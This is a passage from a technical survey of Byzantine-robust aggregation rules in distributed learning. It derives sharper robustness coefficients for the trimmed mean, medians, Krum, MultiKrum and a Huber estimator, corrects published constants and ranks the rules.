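The right-hand side has at most $2f$ terms, whose squares add up to at most $2D$, and the overlap is at least $n-2f$. The squared error is therefore at most $4fD/(n-2f)^2$, so κ is $\frac{4f}{n-2f}(1+\frac{f}{n-2f})$. In the running example this is 2.6, less than half the 5.8 from the Krum-style proof. The new bound is better whenever fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

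Setting $f=0$ is a quick check on such a proof. This rule and the trimmed mean then return the plain average, so their error is zero. The cancellation proofs correctly give κ = 0, while the Krum-style proof still gives κ = 4.

### What the rules cost to compute

Allouah and colleagues also list how the amount of computation each rule needs grows with the number of workers $n$ and the number of parameters $d$. The notation $O(\cdot)$ ignores constant factors.

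| Rule | Proved κ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n−2f)) | O(dn²) |
| Geometric median, to accuracy ε | 4(1 + f/(n−2f))², if exact | O(dn + d/ε²) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n−2f))² | O(dn) |
| Trimmed mean | (6f/(n−2f))(1 + f/(n−2f)) | O(dn log n) |

Krum requires the most computation for large groups because it uses the distance between every pair of vectors. With 17 workers that is 136 distances, each over all $d$ coordinates. The logarithm for the trimmed mean comes from sorting the values in each coordinate. For the geometric median, halving ε quadruples the second term.

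All four rules run in time linear in $d$. Minimum-diameter averaging does too, but like SMEA it has to search every set of $n-f$ workers, which adds a term of order $\binom{n}{f}n^2$.

### Common errors in certificates

A valid proof of the bound may assume nothing about the honest set $S$ except its size. For example, comparative gradient elimination drops the $f$ longest vectors, so it returns exactly the honest average whenever the Byzantine vectors are the longest. A proof that assumes this case would give κ = 0, although the rule has no finite κ.

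Another error is to let the constant, or a setting of the rule, depend on the unknown spread, as the certified radius of centred clipping does. Gaucher and colleagues repair that rule by taking the radius from the data. In each pass, it equals the distance from the current guess to the $2f$-th furthest vector. They also divide the sum of the clipped deviations by $n-f$ instead of $n$. They prove that one pass turns a squared error $e$ into at most

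$$\frac{2f}{n-f}\,(e+\text{spread}).$$

If $n>3f$, repeated passes lower the bound towards $2f/(n-3f)$ times the spread, or 1.6 times in the running example. After a finite number of passes, the bound still depends on the starting guess, but the server can start from the coordinate-wise median, whose error is also bounded. Combining the two bounds proves κ = 1.65 after ten passes.

Copying constants is also risky. Gaucher and colleagues attribute the coefficients in their tables to Allouah and colleagues but print an extra 6 inside the bracket for two rules, giving $\frac{6f}{n-2f}(1+\frac{6f}{n-2f})$ for the trimmed mean and $6(1+\frac{6f}{n-2f})$ for Krum. In the running example, this raises the trimmed mean from 3.9 to 9.8 and Krum from 8.7 to 22. The larger values are still valid upper bounds, but they wrongly place the trimmed mean behind the two medians, whose entries are correct. Gaucher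 and colleagues also state that the trimmed mean needs roughly $n>25f$ for a coefficient below 1. The original formula requires only $n>8.9f$, and even the misprinted one requires $n>11.7f$.

Other copying errors make the coefficient too small. Bolatov and colleagues also write their unsquared coefficient as κ, and it is 2.9 for the geometric median in the running example. Someone who mistook it for the squared coefficient would claim a guarantee almost three times as strong as the proof supports.

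The summary table in the main text of Allouah and colleagues omits numerical constants, as noted in its caption, and lists Krum's coefficient as $1+f/(n-2f)$. This gives 1.44 in the running example, which is too small to be a valid κ because Krum's squared error on the eight ones and nine zeros is 1.6 times the spread. The coefficients in the appendix, described as "exact" in the caption, include the constants but are not necessarily the smallest possible.

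## Finding the smallest coefficient a rule can have

The 2023 proof establishes κ = 3.9 for the trimmed mean with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. This bound is loose, because no input gives a ratio of squared error to honest spread above 0.44. For the eight ones and nine zeros, the ratio is only 0.12.

### The exact coefficient

Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient of a rule $F$ as

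$$\kappa^*(F)=\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S}\ \frac{\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2},$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of $n-f$ workers. The supremum is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, so κ* is the smallest κ for which the rule is (f,κ)-robust. They leave out the case 0/0, in which all of $S$ agrees and the rule returns the common value. A non-zero error over a zero spread makes κ* infinite.

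A proved κ is only an upper bound on κ*. A rule that is (f,κ)-robust with κ = 0.44 is also (f,κ)-robust with κ = 3.9, so a proof of κ = 3.9 can be correct even though κ* is much smaller. Lower bounds are easier to find, since any single choice of inputs and $S$ gives one. A computer search over inputs can therefore show that a coefficient is too small to be valid, but not that it is large enough. Allouah and colleagues call their 2023 analysis tight, meaning that it has the right order of magnitude, though the constants can still be far off.

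### A limit for every rule

Suppose 13 of the 17 workers send 0 and four send 1. If those 13 are the honest workers, their spread is zero, and any rule with a finite coefficient must return 0. But the honest workers could also be the four that sent 1 and nine of those that sent 0. Their average is then 4/13 and their spread is (4/13)(9/13) = 36/169. The squared error of the output 0 is 16/169, which is 4/9 of the spread.

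With $n-f$ zeros and $f$ ones, the same steps give

$$\kappa^*\ \ge\ \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

for every rule. Allouah and colleagues proved this bound in 2023. For 17 workers it is 0.07 with one Byzantine worker, 0.44 with four and 8 with eight. If half of the workers or more could be Byzantine, the zeros and the ones could each contain a complete honest set. The rule would have to return both 0 and 1, so no rule would have a finite coefficient.

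### The trimmed mean reaches the limit

Bareilles and colleagues list the coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians as open problems. Short calculations based on one inequality about subsets determine two of the three exactly and nearly determine the third.

Let $V$ be the spread of the $N=n-f$ vectors in $S$, and let $A$ be a subset of $a$ of them. Then

$$\|\bar x_A-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{N-a}{a}\,V .$$

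To see this, let Δ be the offset of $A$'s mean from $\bar x_S$. Deviations from $\bar x_S$ sum to zero over all $N$ vectors, so the mean of the other $N-a$ vectors has offset $-a\Delta/(N-a)$. The squared deviations in each group sum to at least the group's size times the squared offset of its mean. Adding the two groups gives $\frac{aN}{N-a}\|\Delta\|^2\le NV$, which is the inequality. Equality holds when the vectors within each group are identical.

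By the lemma in the previous section, it is enough to study the trimmed mean of single numbers. Its output never falls when an input rises. The Byzantine workers therefore push the output highest by sending values above all the honest ones. The rule then discards these $f$ values at the top and the $f$ lowest honest values at the bottom. It returns the mean of the $n-2f$ highest honest values. Setting $N=n-f$ and $a=n-2f$ in the inequality shows that the squared error is at most $\frac{f}{n-2f}V$. Values far below the honest ones give the same bound, so

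$$\kappa^*(\text{trimmed mean})=\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

This coefficient equals the lower bound for every rule, so no rule can have a smaller one. In the running example it is 4/9, and the 2023 value is 8.7 times as large. The training guarantees discussed later are proportional to κ, so they improve by the same factor. Slightly more than three workers in total per Byzantine worker are now enough for a coefficient below 1, whereas under the 2023 formula it took about nine.

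So far the rule has dropped exactly $f$ values at each end, but a server may have to guess $f$. Suppose it drops $\hat f\ge f$ values at each end. If the Byzantine values are the highest, the rule drops all $f$ of them and also the $\hat f-f$ highest honest values. Dropping those honest values can only lower the output, so the output is at most the mean of the $n-f-\hat f$ highest honest values. This gives a coefficient of $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. With 4 Byzantine workers among 17, dropping seven values at each end instead of four raises the coefficient from 0.44 to 1.17.

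Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that no rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ Byzantine workers can have a smaller coefficient than this when only $f$ are present. The trimmed mean matches this bound exactly, though they conclude that it does not because they rely on the loose 2023 coefficient. To match the bound, they construct a rule that combines Krum with a mixing step, but its proven coefficient is 84 times the bound.

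Chen and colleagues also list coefficients for the case without Byzantine workers, and credit them to Yang, Shi and Li (2025), *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. For a trimmed mean of 17 values that drops four at each end, the listed coefficient is 4/13, which matches the formula above for $f=0$. Yang and colleagues show more generally that preparing for more Byzantine workers increases the worst-case error when none are present.

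### The coordinate-wise median

The same reasoning works for the median when $n$ is odd. With 17 workers, the median is the ninth-smallest value. If the four Byzantine values lie above all 13 honest ones, the median is the ninth-smallest honest value. Four other honest values are at least as large, so the median cannot exceed the mean of the five highest honest values. The subset inequality with $N=13$ and $a=5$ then bounds the squared error by 8/5 of the spread.

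In general, $a=\frac{n+1}{2}-f$ and

$$\kappa^*(\text{coordinate-wise median})=\frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}\qquad(n\text{ odd}).$$

The example of eight ones and nine zeros reaches this value, so it is the worst possible input for the median with these numbers of workers. The 2023 proof gave 8.3. With $f=0$ and 17 workers, the formula gives 8/9, the same value that Chen and colleagues list.

The median has a large coefficient even when few workers are Byzantine. With one Byzantine worker among 1,001, its coefficient is 1.0, while the trimmed mean's is 0.001.

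### The geometric median

In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so its coefficient is also at least 1.6 in the running example. The coefficient is at most $n/(n-2f)$, here 1.89, in any dimension.

Let $y$ be the geometric median and $r$ its distance from $\bar x_S$. Let $q$ be the point on the line from $y$ through $\bar x_S$ that lies a distance $\rho r$ beyond $\bar x_S$, where $\rho=(n-2f)/n$. For each worker $i$ in $S$, let $\theta_i$ be the angle at $y$ between the directions to $x_i$ and to $q$.

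1. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing from $y$ to the $n$ received vectors cancel. The $f$ workers outside $S$ can contribute at most $f$ in any direction, so $\sum_{i\in S}\cos\theta_i\le f$.
2. The vector $x_i$ lies on a ray from $y$. The nearest point of that ray to $q$ is at distance $\|y-q\|\sin\theta_i$ if the angle is below 90°, and at distance $\|y-q\|$ otherwise. Both are at least $\|y-q\|\sin(\theta_i/2)$. Since $\|y-q\|=(1+\rho)r$, this gives $\|x_i-q\|^2\ge(1+\rho)^2r^2(1-\cos\theta_i)/2$.
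3. Average over $S$. The left-hand side becomes $V+\rho^2r^2$, and by step 1 the right-hand side is at least $(1+\rho)^2r^2\,\frac{n-2f}{2(n-f)}$. Inserting the value of ρ leaves $r^2\le\frac{n}{n-2f}V$.

If some $x_i$ equals $y$, its unit vector in step 1 is undefined. Some vector of length at most 1 then takes its place, and the inequality in step 2 still holds when that vector's component towards $q$ replaces $\cos\theta_i$.

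The bound replaces the 2023 value of 8.3. With no Byzantine workers, the bound equals 1, the value Chen and colleagues list for the geometric median.

### Krum

Bareilles and colleagues use the configuration of ones and zeros to prove that Krum's coefficient is also at least $(n-1)/(n-2f+1)$ for odd $n$. This bound is 1.6 here, but Krum does worse on inputs with more than one coordinate.

Let nine honest workers send vectors whose first coordinate is 0. These vectors are all equally far from one another, have mean zero, and each lie at squared distance 5/13 from the origin. The other four honest workers send −1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The four Byzantine workers send 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere.

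Counting itself, a Byzantine vector's 13 nearest neighbours are the four Byzantine vectors and the nine honest ones in the middle. Its squared distances to them add up to 9(1 + 5/13) ≈ 12.46. A vector in the middle has the same total, since the other eight are at squared distance 0.865 each and four more neighbours are at squared distance 18/13. If the Byzantine workers send slightly less than 1, their total drops below all the others and Krum returns their vector. The honest average has first coordinate −4/13, so the squared error approaches (17/13)² ≈ 1.71. The spread is 81/169 ≈ 0.48, so the ratio of squared error to spread approaches 3.57.

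The same construction gives

$$\kappa^*(\text{Krum})\ge\Bigl(\frac{n}{n-2f}\Bigr)^2$$

when $n>3f$ and the model has at least $n-2f$ parameters. This is always above 1, so Krum's coefficient cannot vanish as the Byzantine fraction does. In the running example, Krum is certainly worse than both medians by this measure, which the published lower bound of 1.6 could not establish.

From above, Bareilles and colleagues prove $\kappa^*\le(\sqrt2+1)^2\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$, or 8.42, by tuning the factors of 2 in the 2023 argument. The subset inequality removes more of the slack. For any received vector $x$ with score $s(x)$, let $U$ be the set of workers that belong both to $S$ and to the $n-f$ nearest neighbours of $x$. It has at least $n-2f$ members. The older proof compares $x$ with each member of $U$ separately. Comparing it with their mean $\bar x_U$ gives

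$$\|x-\bar x_S\|\le\|x-\bar x_U\|+\|\bar x_U-\bar x_S\|\le\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,s(x)}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}\,V}.$$

The first term uses the fact that the squared distance to a mean is at most the mean squared distance. The second is the subset inequality. Krum's winning score is at most $2V$, so

$$\kappa^*(\text{Krum})\le\frac{\bigl(\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt f\bigr)^2}{n-2f},$$

which is 5.60 in the running example. The exact value lies between 3.57 and 5.60.

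### MultiKrum

For MultiKrum, Bareilles and colleagues split the $m$ selected vectors into those from $S$ and those from outside. Jensen's inequality bounds the contribution of the first group by the spread of $S$. The second group has at most $f$ members. Their scores are low because MultiKrum selected them, and a vector with a low score cannot lie far from $\bar x_S$. For $m=n-f$ the two contributions give

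$$\kappa^*\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2,$$

or 5.35 in the running example. The paper's main theorem prints ≥ in front of its upper bound, but the proof establishes ≤. For smaller $m$, the paper's bound for MultiKrum drops below its bound for Krum only once the rule averages enough vectors. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, that takes nine.

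The paper's lower bound for $m=n-f$ is $4f/(n-2f)$, which holds for $n>3f$. In the running example, four honest workers send −1, nine send 0, and the four Byzantine workers send slightly less than 1. MultiKrum selects the nine zeros first. It then selects all four Byzantine vectors, because they are slightly closer to the zeros than the vectors at −1 are. Its output is close to 4/13, while the honest average is −4/13. The squared error approaches 64/169 and the spread is 36/169, so their ratio approaches 16/9 ≈ 1.78.

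As the Byzantine fraction goes to 0, this lower bound goes to 0 but the upper bound goes to 1. With $f=0$ and $m=n$, MultiKrum is the plain average and its coefficient is 0, so the upper bound is the loose one. It is loose because the proof does not use, in the first group, that the deviations over $S$ sum to zero. The cancellation used for the trimmed mean in 2023 removes this looseness.

1. Suppose MultiKrum selects $u\le f$ vectors from outside $S$. It then misses exactly $u$ members of $S$. The deviations of the selected members from $\bar x_S$ add up to minus those of the missed ones, so this group shifts the output by at most $\sqrt{fV/(n-f)}$.
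2. Every selected outsider has a score no higher than that of any missed member. The score of a member $j$ is at most $\|x_j-\bar x_S\|^2+V$. The outsiders' scores therefore add up to at most $(n-f)V+uV\le nV$.
3. Inserting these scores into the distance bound derived for Krum limits how far the outsiders can shift the output.

Adding the two shifts gives

$$\sqrt{\kappa^*}\le\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{fn}{(n-f)(n-2f)}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} .$$

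In the running example, κ* is therefore at most 2.32. When few workers are Byzantine, the new upper bound and the lower bound both approach $4f/n$, so MultiKrum's coefficient shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine fraction. The trimmed mean's coefficient does too, but MultiKrum's is about four times as large.

### The adaptive Huber estimator

Gaucher and colleagues call their repaired version of centred clipping a multivariate Huber estimator. Its coefficient tends to $2f/(n-3f)$ as the number of passes grows. The proof depends on the radius τ, which is the distance from the current guess $y$ to the $2f$-th furthest vector.

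The $f$ vectors outside $S$ can shift the result by at most $f\tau/(n-f)$, since the rule clips each of them to length $\tau$. Clipping the honest vectors adds a second error, at most the total excess of their distances over $\tau$, divided by $n-f$. At least $f$ of the $2f$ furthest vectors belong to $S$, so this total is at most the sum of those honest vectors' distances minus $f\tau$. When the two errors are added, the $f\tau$ terms cancel, leaving the sum of at most $2f$ honest distances, divided by $n-f$. Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds the new squared error by $\frac{2f}{n-f}$ times the mean squared distance of $S$ from $y$. That mean is the old squared error plus $V$, which gives the one-pass bound stated earlier.

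For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the coefficient is 1.6, the same as the median's. A server that starts from the coordinate-wise median already has a guarantee of 1.6, and each pass preserves it because (8/13)(1.6 + 1) = 1.6. Starting from the trimmed mean gives a better initial guarantee of 0.44, but one pass worsens it to 0.89. Gaucher and colleagues describe their estimator as having the smallest known coefficient. That was true of the published bounds, but the trimmed mean's exact coefficient is smaller for every $f\ge1$.

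| Rule | Formula | κ* for n = 17, f = 4 | Proved in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | f/(n−2f), exact | 0.44 | 3.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (n−1)/(n−2f+1), exact for odd n | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| Geometric median | at most n/(n−2f) | 1.6 to 1.89 | 8.3 |
| Adaptive Huber estimator | at most 2f/(n−3f) | 0.44 to 1.6 | – |
| MultiKrum, m = n−f | at least 4f/(n−2f) for n > 3f | 1.78 to 2.32 | – |
| Krum | at least (n/(n−2f))² for n > 3f | 3.57 to 5.60 | 8.7 |

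### Rules with no finite coefficient

The quickest way to disqualify a rule is to have $n-f$ workers send the same vector and check whether the other $f$ can make the rule return anything else. A trimmed mean fails this test if it drops fewer than $f$ values at each end. For example, if 13 honest workers send 0 and four Byzantine workers send a large number $R$, a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end keeps one $R$ and returns $R/11$.

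Clipping at a fixed radius fails even if the Byzantine workers behave honestly. Suppose the server shortens every vector longer than 1 to length 1 and then applies a robust rule. If all 13 workers send 2, the rule receives 13 ones and returns 1, so the error is 1 although the honest spread is zero. A larger radius fails in the same way when the workers send longer vectors. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) states that no (f,κ)-robust rule keeps a finite coefficient after clipping at a fixed radius. The paper also tested clipping on handwritten digits, with ten honest workers holding very different data and three adversarial ones. A fixed radius of 2 protected the model when the adversaries reversed the signs of their gradients, but not when they trained on wrong labels.

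Centred clipping with a fixed radius fails too, as the earlier counterexample showed. The 2024 paper's method, adaptive robust clipping, takes the radius from the data instead. It shortens the $k=\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$ longest vectors to the length of the next longest. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, it shortens the six longest to the length of the seventh, so at least seven of the 13 honest vectors keep their length. Clipping provably raises the coefficient by at most the ratio of clipped to unclipped honest vectors, which is at most 6/7 here. The trimmed mean's guaranteed coefficient therefore rises from 0.44 to 1.30 but stays finite. If all 13 honest workers send 2, the seventh-longest vector has length 2 whatever the Byzantine workers send, so the honest vectors reach the rule unchanged.

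## Ranking the rules for a given number of workers

For most rules, the exact coefficient κ* is unknown, and we have only lower and upper bounds on it. We therefore rank the rules by comparing their best known bounds for a fixed $n$ and a fixed number $f$ of Byzantine workers to allow for. We can conclude that one rule is better than another only if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound. If those two bounds are equal, we can conclude only that the first rule is no worse. If the intervals overlap, we cannot rank the two rules until someone finds a sharper proof or a worse input.

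### Two settings

The published bounds below come from Allouah and colleagues, Bareilles and colleagues, and Gaucher and colleagues. The "best" columns use the sharper arguments from the previous section and one new lower bound for the Huber estimator.

| Rule | 17 workers, 4 Byzantine: published | best | 101 workers, 5 Byzantine: published | best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.44–3.9 | 0.44 | 0.055–0.35 | 0.055 |
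| Adaptive Huber estimator | 0.44–1.6 | 1.17–1.6 | 0.055–0.12 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.86–8.3 | 1.6 | 1.0–4.5 | 1.09 |
| Geometric median | 0.86–8.3 | 1.6–1.89 | 1.0–4.5 | 1.09–1.11 |
| MultiKrum, m = n−f | 1.78–5.35 | 1.78–2.32 | 0.22–1.9 | 0.22–0.23 |
| Krum | 1.6–8.4 | 3.57–5.60 | 1.09–6.1 | 1.23–2.85 |

The new bound for the Huber estimator comes from a bad input. Suppose seven honest workers send 1, while the other six honest workers and all four Byzantine workers send 0. If the server starts from the coordinate-wise median, its first estimate is 0. The clipping radius is the distance to the eighth-furthest vector, which is also 0, so the estimate stays at 0. The honest average is 7/13 and the spread is 42/169, so the squared error is 7/6 of the spread. In general, having $2f-1$ honest workers send 1 gives a ratio of $(2f-1)/(n-3f+1)$, which is 0.10 in the larger setting.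 The estimator is therefore strictly worse than the trimmed mean in both settings, which the published bounds left open.

With 17 workers, the published intervals determine how the rules compare in only two of the fifteen pairs. The Huber estimator is better than MultiKrum and no worse than Krum. The sharper intervals determine every comparison except the one between MultiKrum and the geometric median, whose intervals overlap between 1.78 and 1.89. The trimmed mean ranks first, followed by the Huber estimator, which is no worse than the coordinate-wise median, and Krum ranks last. With 101 workers, the sharper intervals determine every comparison.

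MultiKrum also has a free parameter, the number $m$ of vectors it averages. Bareilles and colleagues call $m=n-f$ the strongest candidate because it has the smallest upper bound, but a smaller upper bound does not settle the matter. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, their upper bound for $m=11$ is 6.5, and their worst-case configuration gives a lower bound of only 1.12. That interval contains the whole interval for $m=13$, so $m=11$ could be better or worse. (Their general formula for this lower bound contains a slip. At $m=13$ it gives 1.27, although their own theorem gives 1.78. The figure of 1.12 comes from evaluating the configuration directly.)

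### How published upper bounds mislead

With 17 workers, the trimmed mean should rank first, and the coordinate-wise median should rank ahead of MultiKrum. Sorting the rules by published upper bound instead puts the Huber estimator first, followed by the trimmed mean, MultiKrum, the two medians and Krum.

The coordinate-wise median's actual coefficient is 1.6 and Krum's is at least 3.57. The 2023 coefficients are much closer together, at 8.3 for both medians and 8.7 for Krum. The two medians have the same 2023 coefficient only because they share a proof.

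With one more Byzantine worker, the 2023 figures reverse the order and would lead a reader to choose Krum, which is worse than both medians. For 17 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the figures are 10.3 for Krum and 11.8 for the medians, but Krum's true coefficient is at least 5.9, while the coordinate-wise median's is 2 and the geometric median's is at most 2.43. Krum is worse than both medians whenever $f\ge1$, $n>3f$ and the model has at least $n-2f$ parameters, because its coefficient is then at least $(n/(n-2f))^2$ and theirs are at most $n/(n-2f)$.

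### Orders of magnitude and actual numbers

Allouah and colleagues call Krum and the medians suboptimal because their coefficients do not shrink in proportion to $f/n$, as the trimmed mean's does. The coefficients of MultiKrum and the Huber estimator also shrink in this way, so neither rule is suboptimal by this standard.

This classification is correct, but how much it matters depends on $f$. With 17 workers, the coordinate-wise median's coefficient is 15 times the trimmed mean's if one worker is Byzantine, 3.6 times if four are, and 1.7 times if seven are. If eight are Byzantine, the coefficients are equal, because a trimmed mean that drops eight values at each end keeps only the middle one.

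A rule from the better class can even rank below one from the worse class. With 17 workers, MultiKrum ranks above the coordinate-wise median when at most three are Byzantine, though only narrowly at three, where its coefficient is at most 1.32 and the median's is 1.33. With four or five Byzantine workers, the median ranks higher. In large groups, MultiKrum is better when up to a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, and the median is better when the fraction is between a quarter and a third. The bounds don't establish which is better between a fifth and a quarter. The 101-worker setting is well within the range where MultiKrum is better, and MultiKrum's coefficient there is about a fifth of the median's.

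### Why the three criteria disagree

Papers differ on whether the same rules are robust. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023), which works with (δ,c)-robust aggregators, lists Krum and both medians as rules that "lack robustness". *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* lists these three rules and Bulyan as satisfying a relaxed form of (α,f)-Byzantine resilience. Krum and both medians also satisfy (f,κ)-robustness, each with its own coefficient.

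Much of the disagreement disappears once $n$ and $f$ are fixed. The earlier conversions turn an upper bound on κ into a constant for each of the other criteria. For (α,f)-resilience, the constant is the minimum ratio of the gradient's length to the noise's length, assuming identically distributed honest gradients.

| Rule | Gradient ÷ noise, n = 17, f = 4 | c, n = 17, f = 4 | c, n = 101, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
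| Trimmed mean | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Adaptive Huber estimator | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.3 | 3.4 | 11 |
| Geometric median | 1.4 | 4.0 | 11 |
| MultiKrum, m = n−f | 1.5 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Krum | 2.4 | 12 | 29 |

Each conversion preserves order, so these guarantees rank the rules the same way under all three criteria. The best possible $c$ could in principle give a different order, because it measures error against a different quantity. Under the older constants for (α,f)-resilience, each from its own proof, the original Krum ranked slightly ahead of the geometric median, at 9.7 against 10.4.

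The last two columns show why Krum and the medians are judged not to be robust. From the first setting to the second, the Byzantine fraction falls from 24% to 5%, and the guaranteed $c$ falls for three of the rules but rises for Krum and the medians. The definition requires a single $c$ that works for all fractions, and Karimireddy and colleagues showed with a coin-flip example that Krum and the medians have none. The trimmed mean's $c$ is $1/(2(1-2\delta))$, so $c=1$ works for every fraction up to a quarter.

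(α,f)-resilience has no such requirement. It compares the error with the length of the gradient, so a rule whose error never vanishes still passes wherever the gradient is long enough. The Nesterov paper relaxes the moment bounds but keeps the direction condition and applies it to workers with different data. For Krum, it relies on the 2017 proof, which, as the paper notes, assumes independent, identically distributed and unbiased gradients. On the eight ones and nine zeros, Krum and both medians return 0, which violates the direction condition at every angle.

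(f,κ)-robustness sets no threshold for κ, which can depend on $n$ and $f$. Any rule whose error is at most a finite multiple of the spread meets the definition, and the user decides whether that multiple is acceptable.

The unsquared version of the criterion seems to change the ranking. Bolatov and colleagues give the coordinate-wise median a coefficient of $2\sqrt d\,(1+f/(n-2f))$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, while the geometric median's bound lacks the factor $\sqrt d$. For a million parameters and the usual 17 workers, that is 2,900 against 2.9. They describe this dependence on dimension as a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules, but it comes from the proof and not from the rule. Let $e$ be the error vector, $u_i$ the deviation of worker $i$'s vector from the honest average, and $K$ the rule's coefficient for single numbers. In coordinate $k$, $|e_k|$ is at most $K$ times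 the mean of $|u_{ik}|$ over the honest workers. Multiplying by $|e_k|$, adding over the coordinates and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each worker gives

$$\|e\|^2\le K\,\|e\|\cdot\operatorname{mean}_i\|u_i\| .$$

Dividing by $\|e\|$ leaves the same $K$ in every dimension.

For single numbers, the smallest possible $K$ is $(n-f)/(n-2f+1)$ for the median when $n$ is odd, and $(n-f)/(2(n-2f))$ for the trimmed mean. In the running example these are 1.3 and 0.72. No rule can have a smaller $K$ than the trimmed mean, so the trimmed mean also ranks first under this criterion. The geometric median's $K$ is at least 1.3, so the coordinate-wise median is no worse than the geometric median here either.

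### The price of assuming too many Byzantine workers

In practice the server sets its rule for an assumed number $\hat f$ of Byzantine workers. If $f\le\hat f$ of them are present, the trimmed mean's coefficient is $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$, which matches the lower bound of Chen and colleagues. The table gives this coefficient for 17 workers, with "None" where it is not finite.

| Values dropped at each end (f̂) | No Byzantine workers | 1 Byzantine | 4 Byzantine |
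|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | none |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.23 | none |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| 8 (the median) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

(For $f=0$, a remark in Chen and colleagues' paper gives $\hat f/(n-2\hat f)$, but the paper's own table has the correct $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$.)

When four workers are Byzantine, assuming five raises the coefficient by about 40%, while assuming three removes the guarantee. A server that is unsure of the number should therefore overestimate it, but not automatically assume the maximum. The coordinate-wise median needs no estimate of $f$ because it always guards against the largest possible number, which raises its coefficient. If the server can rule out eight Byzantine workers, a trimmed mean set for seven has a smaller coefficient than the median, however many are actually present.

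Overestimating the number of Byzantine workers also raises the coefficients of other rules. The coefficient that Chen and colleagues prove for Krum is $6(n-f)/(n-f-\hat f)$, which rises from 8.7 to 13 if the server assumes seven Byzantine workers when there are four. Both figures are loose upper bounds, so they do not show how much the true coefficient rises.

### The risk of assuming too few

Chen and colleagues also prove that for every $\hat f$ there is a rule that tolerates $\hat f$ Byzantine workers but has no finite coefficient for any larger number, and that training with such a rule can diverge. In their experiments with 16 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, a trimmed mean set to tolerate three reached at most 26% accuracy in classifying images into ten classes. The theorem guarantees only that at least one such rule exists for each $\hat f$, and rules differ in how they respond to more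 Byzantine workers than they were set to tolerate.

- MultiKrum, like the trimmed mean, loses its guarantee as soon as $\hat f$ is one too low. Set for three Byzantine workers, it averages 14 of the 17 vectors, and only 13 are honest.
- Krum has a margin of one when the honest workers agree. Suppose all 13 send 0 and the server assumes three Byzantine workers instead of four. Each zero then has one Byzantine vector among its 14 nearest, while each Byzantine vector has at least ten zeros among its own, so Krum still returns 0.
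- Krum fails if the server assumes only two. One Byzantine worker sends 100 and the other three send 1,300. With 15 neighbours each, a zero's squared distances add up to 1.70 million and those of the vector at 100 to 1.57 million. Krum returns 100, and multiplying the Byzantine values by any factor multiplies the error.
- The medians do not use $\hat f$. The coordinate-wise median's coefficient rises from 1.6 with four Byzantine workers to 2 with five and 4 with seven.

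Even if the server knows how many of its workers are Byzantine, an $\hat f$ based on their overall share can be too low for a single round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that when only some workers take part in each round, $\hat f$ has to cover the Byzantine workers among those participants. Suppose a server has 101 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and draws 17 at random for each round. On average 0.84 of the 17 are Byzantine, so $\hat f=1$ looks reasonable, but two or more appear in about 20% of rounds. The number of Byzantine participants exceeds $\hat f=2$ in 3.3% of rounds, $\hat f=3$ in 0.26%, and $\hat f=4$ in about one round in 12,800.

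Only $\hat f=5$ provides a guarantee in every round, but in a round with one Byzantine worker, it gives the trimmed mean a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 0.07. With a lower setting, (f,κ)-robustness places no limit on the damage in rounds with more than $\hat f$ Byzantine workers. Such rounds need not ruin training, because, according to the 2026 paper, the damage also depends on what the Byzantine workers send.

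Workers that drop out cause a similar problem. If the server keeps $\hat f=4$ and four Byzantine workers stay, the trimmed mean's coefficient rises from 0.44 with 17 active workers to 1 with twelve and 4 with nine. With eight, the rule discards every value. The 2017 guarantee for the original Krum requires $n\ge2f+3$, so it stops applying earlier, when fewer than eleven workers remain. The server should therefore check the number of active workers in every round before applying the rule.

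## Improving a rule by mixing its inputs first

A server can lower a rule's error without changing the rule. (f,κ)-robustness bounds the squared error by κ times the honest spread, so halving the spread before aggregation halves the bound. A pre-aggregation step tries to reduce the spread by replacing the received vectors with averages of several of them. Krum and the medians can benefit most because they return something close to one typical vector, and no single worker's vector represents all the workers when their data differ.

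### What a mixing step has to achieve

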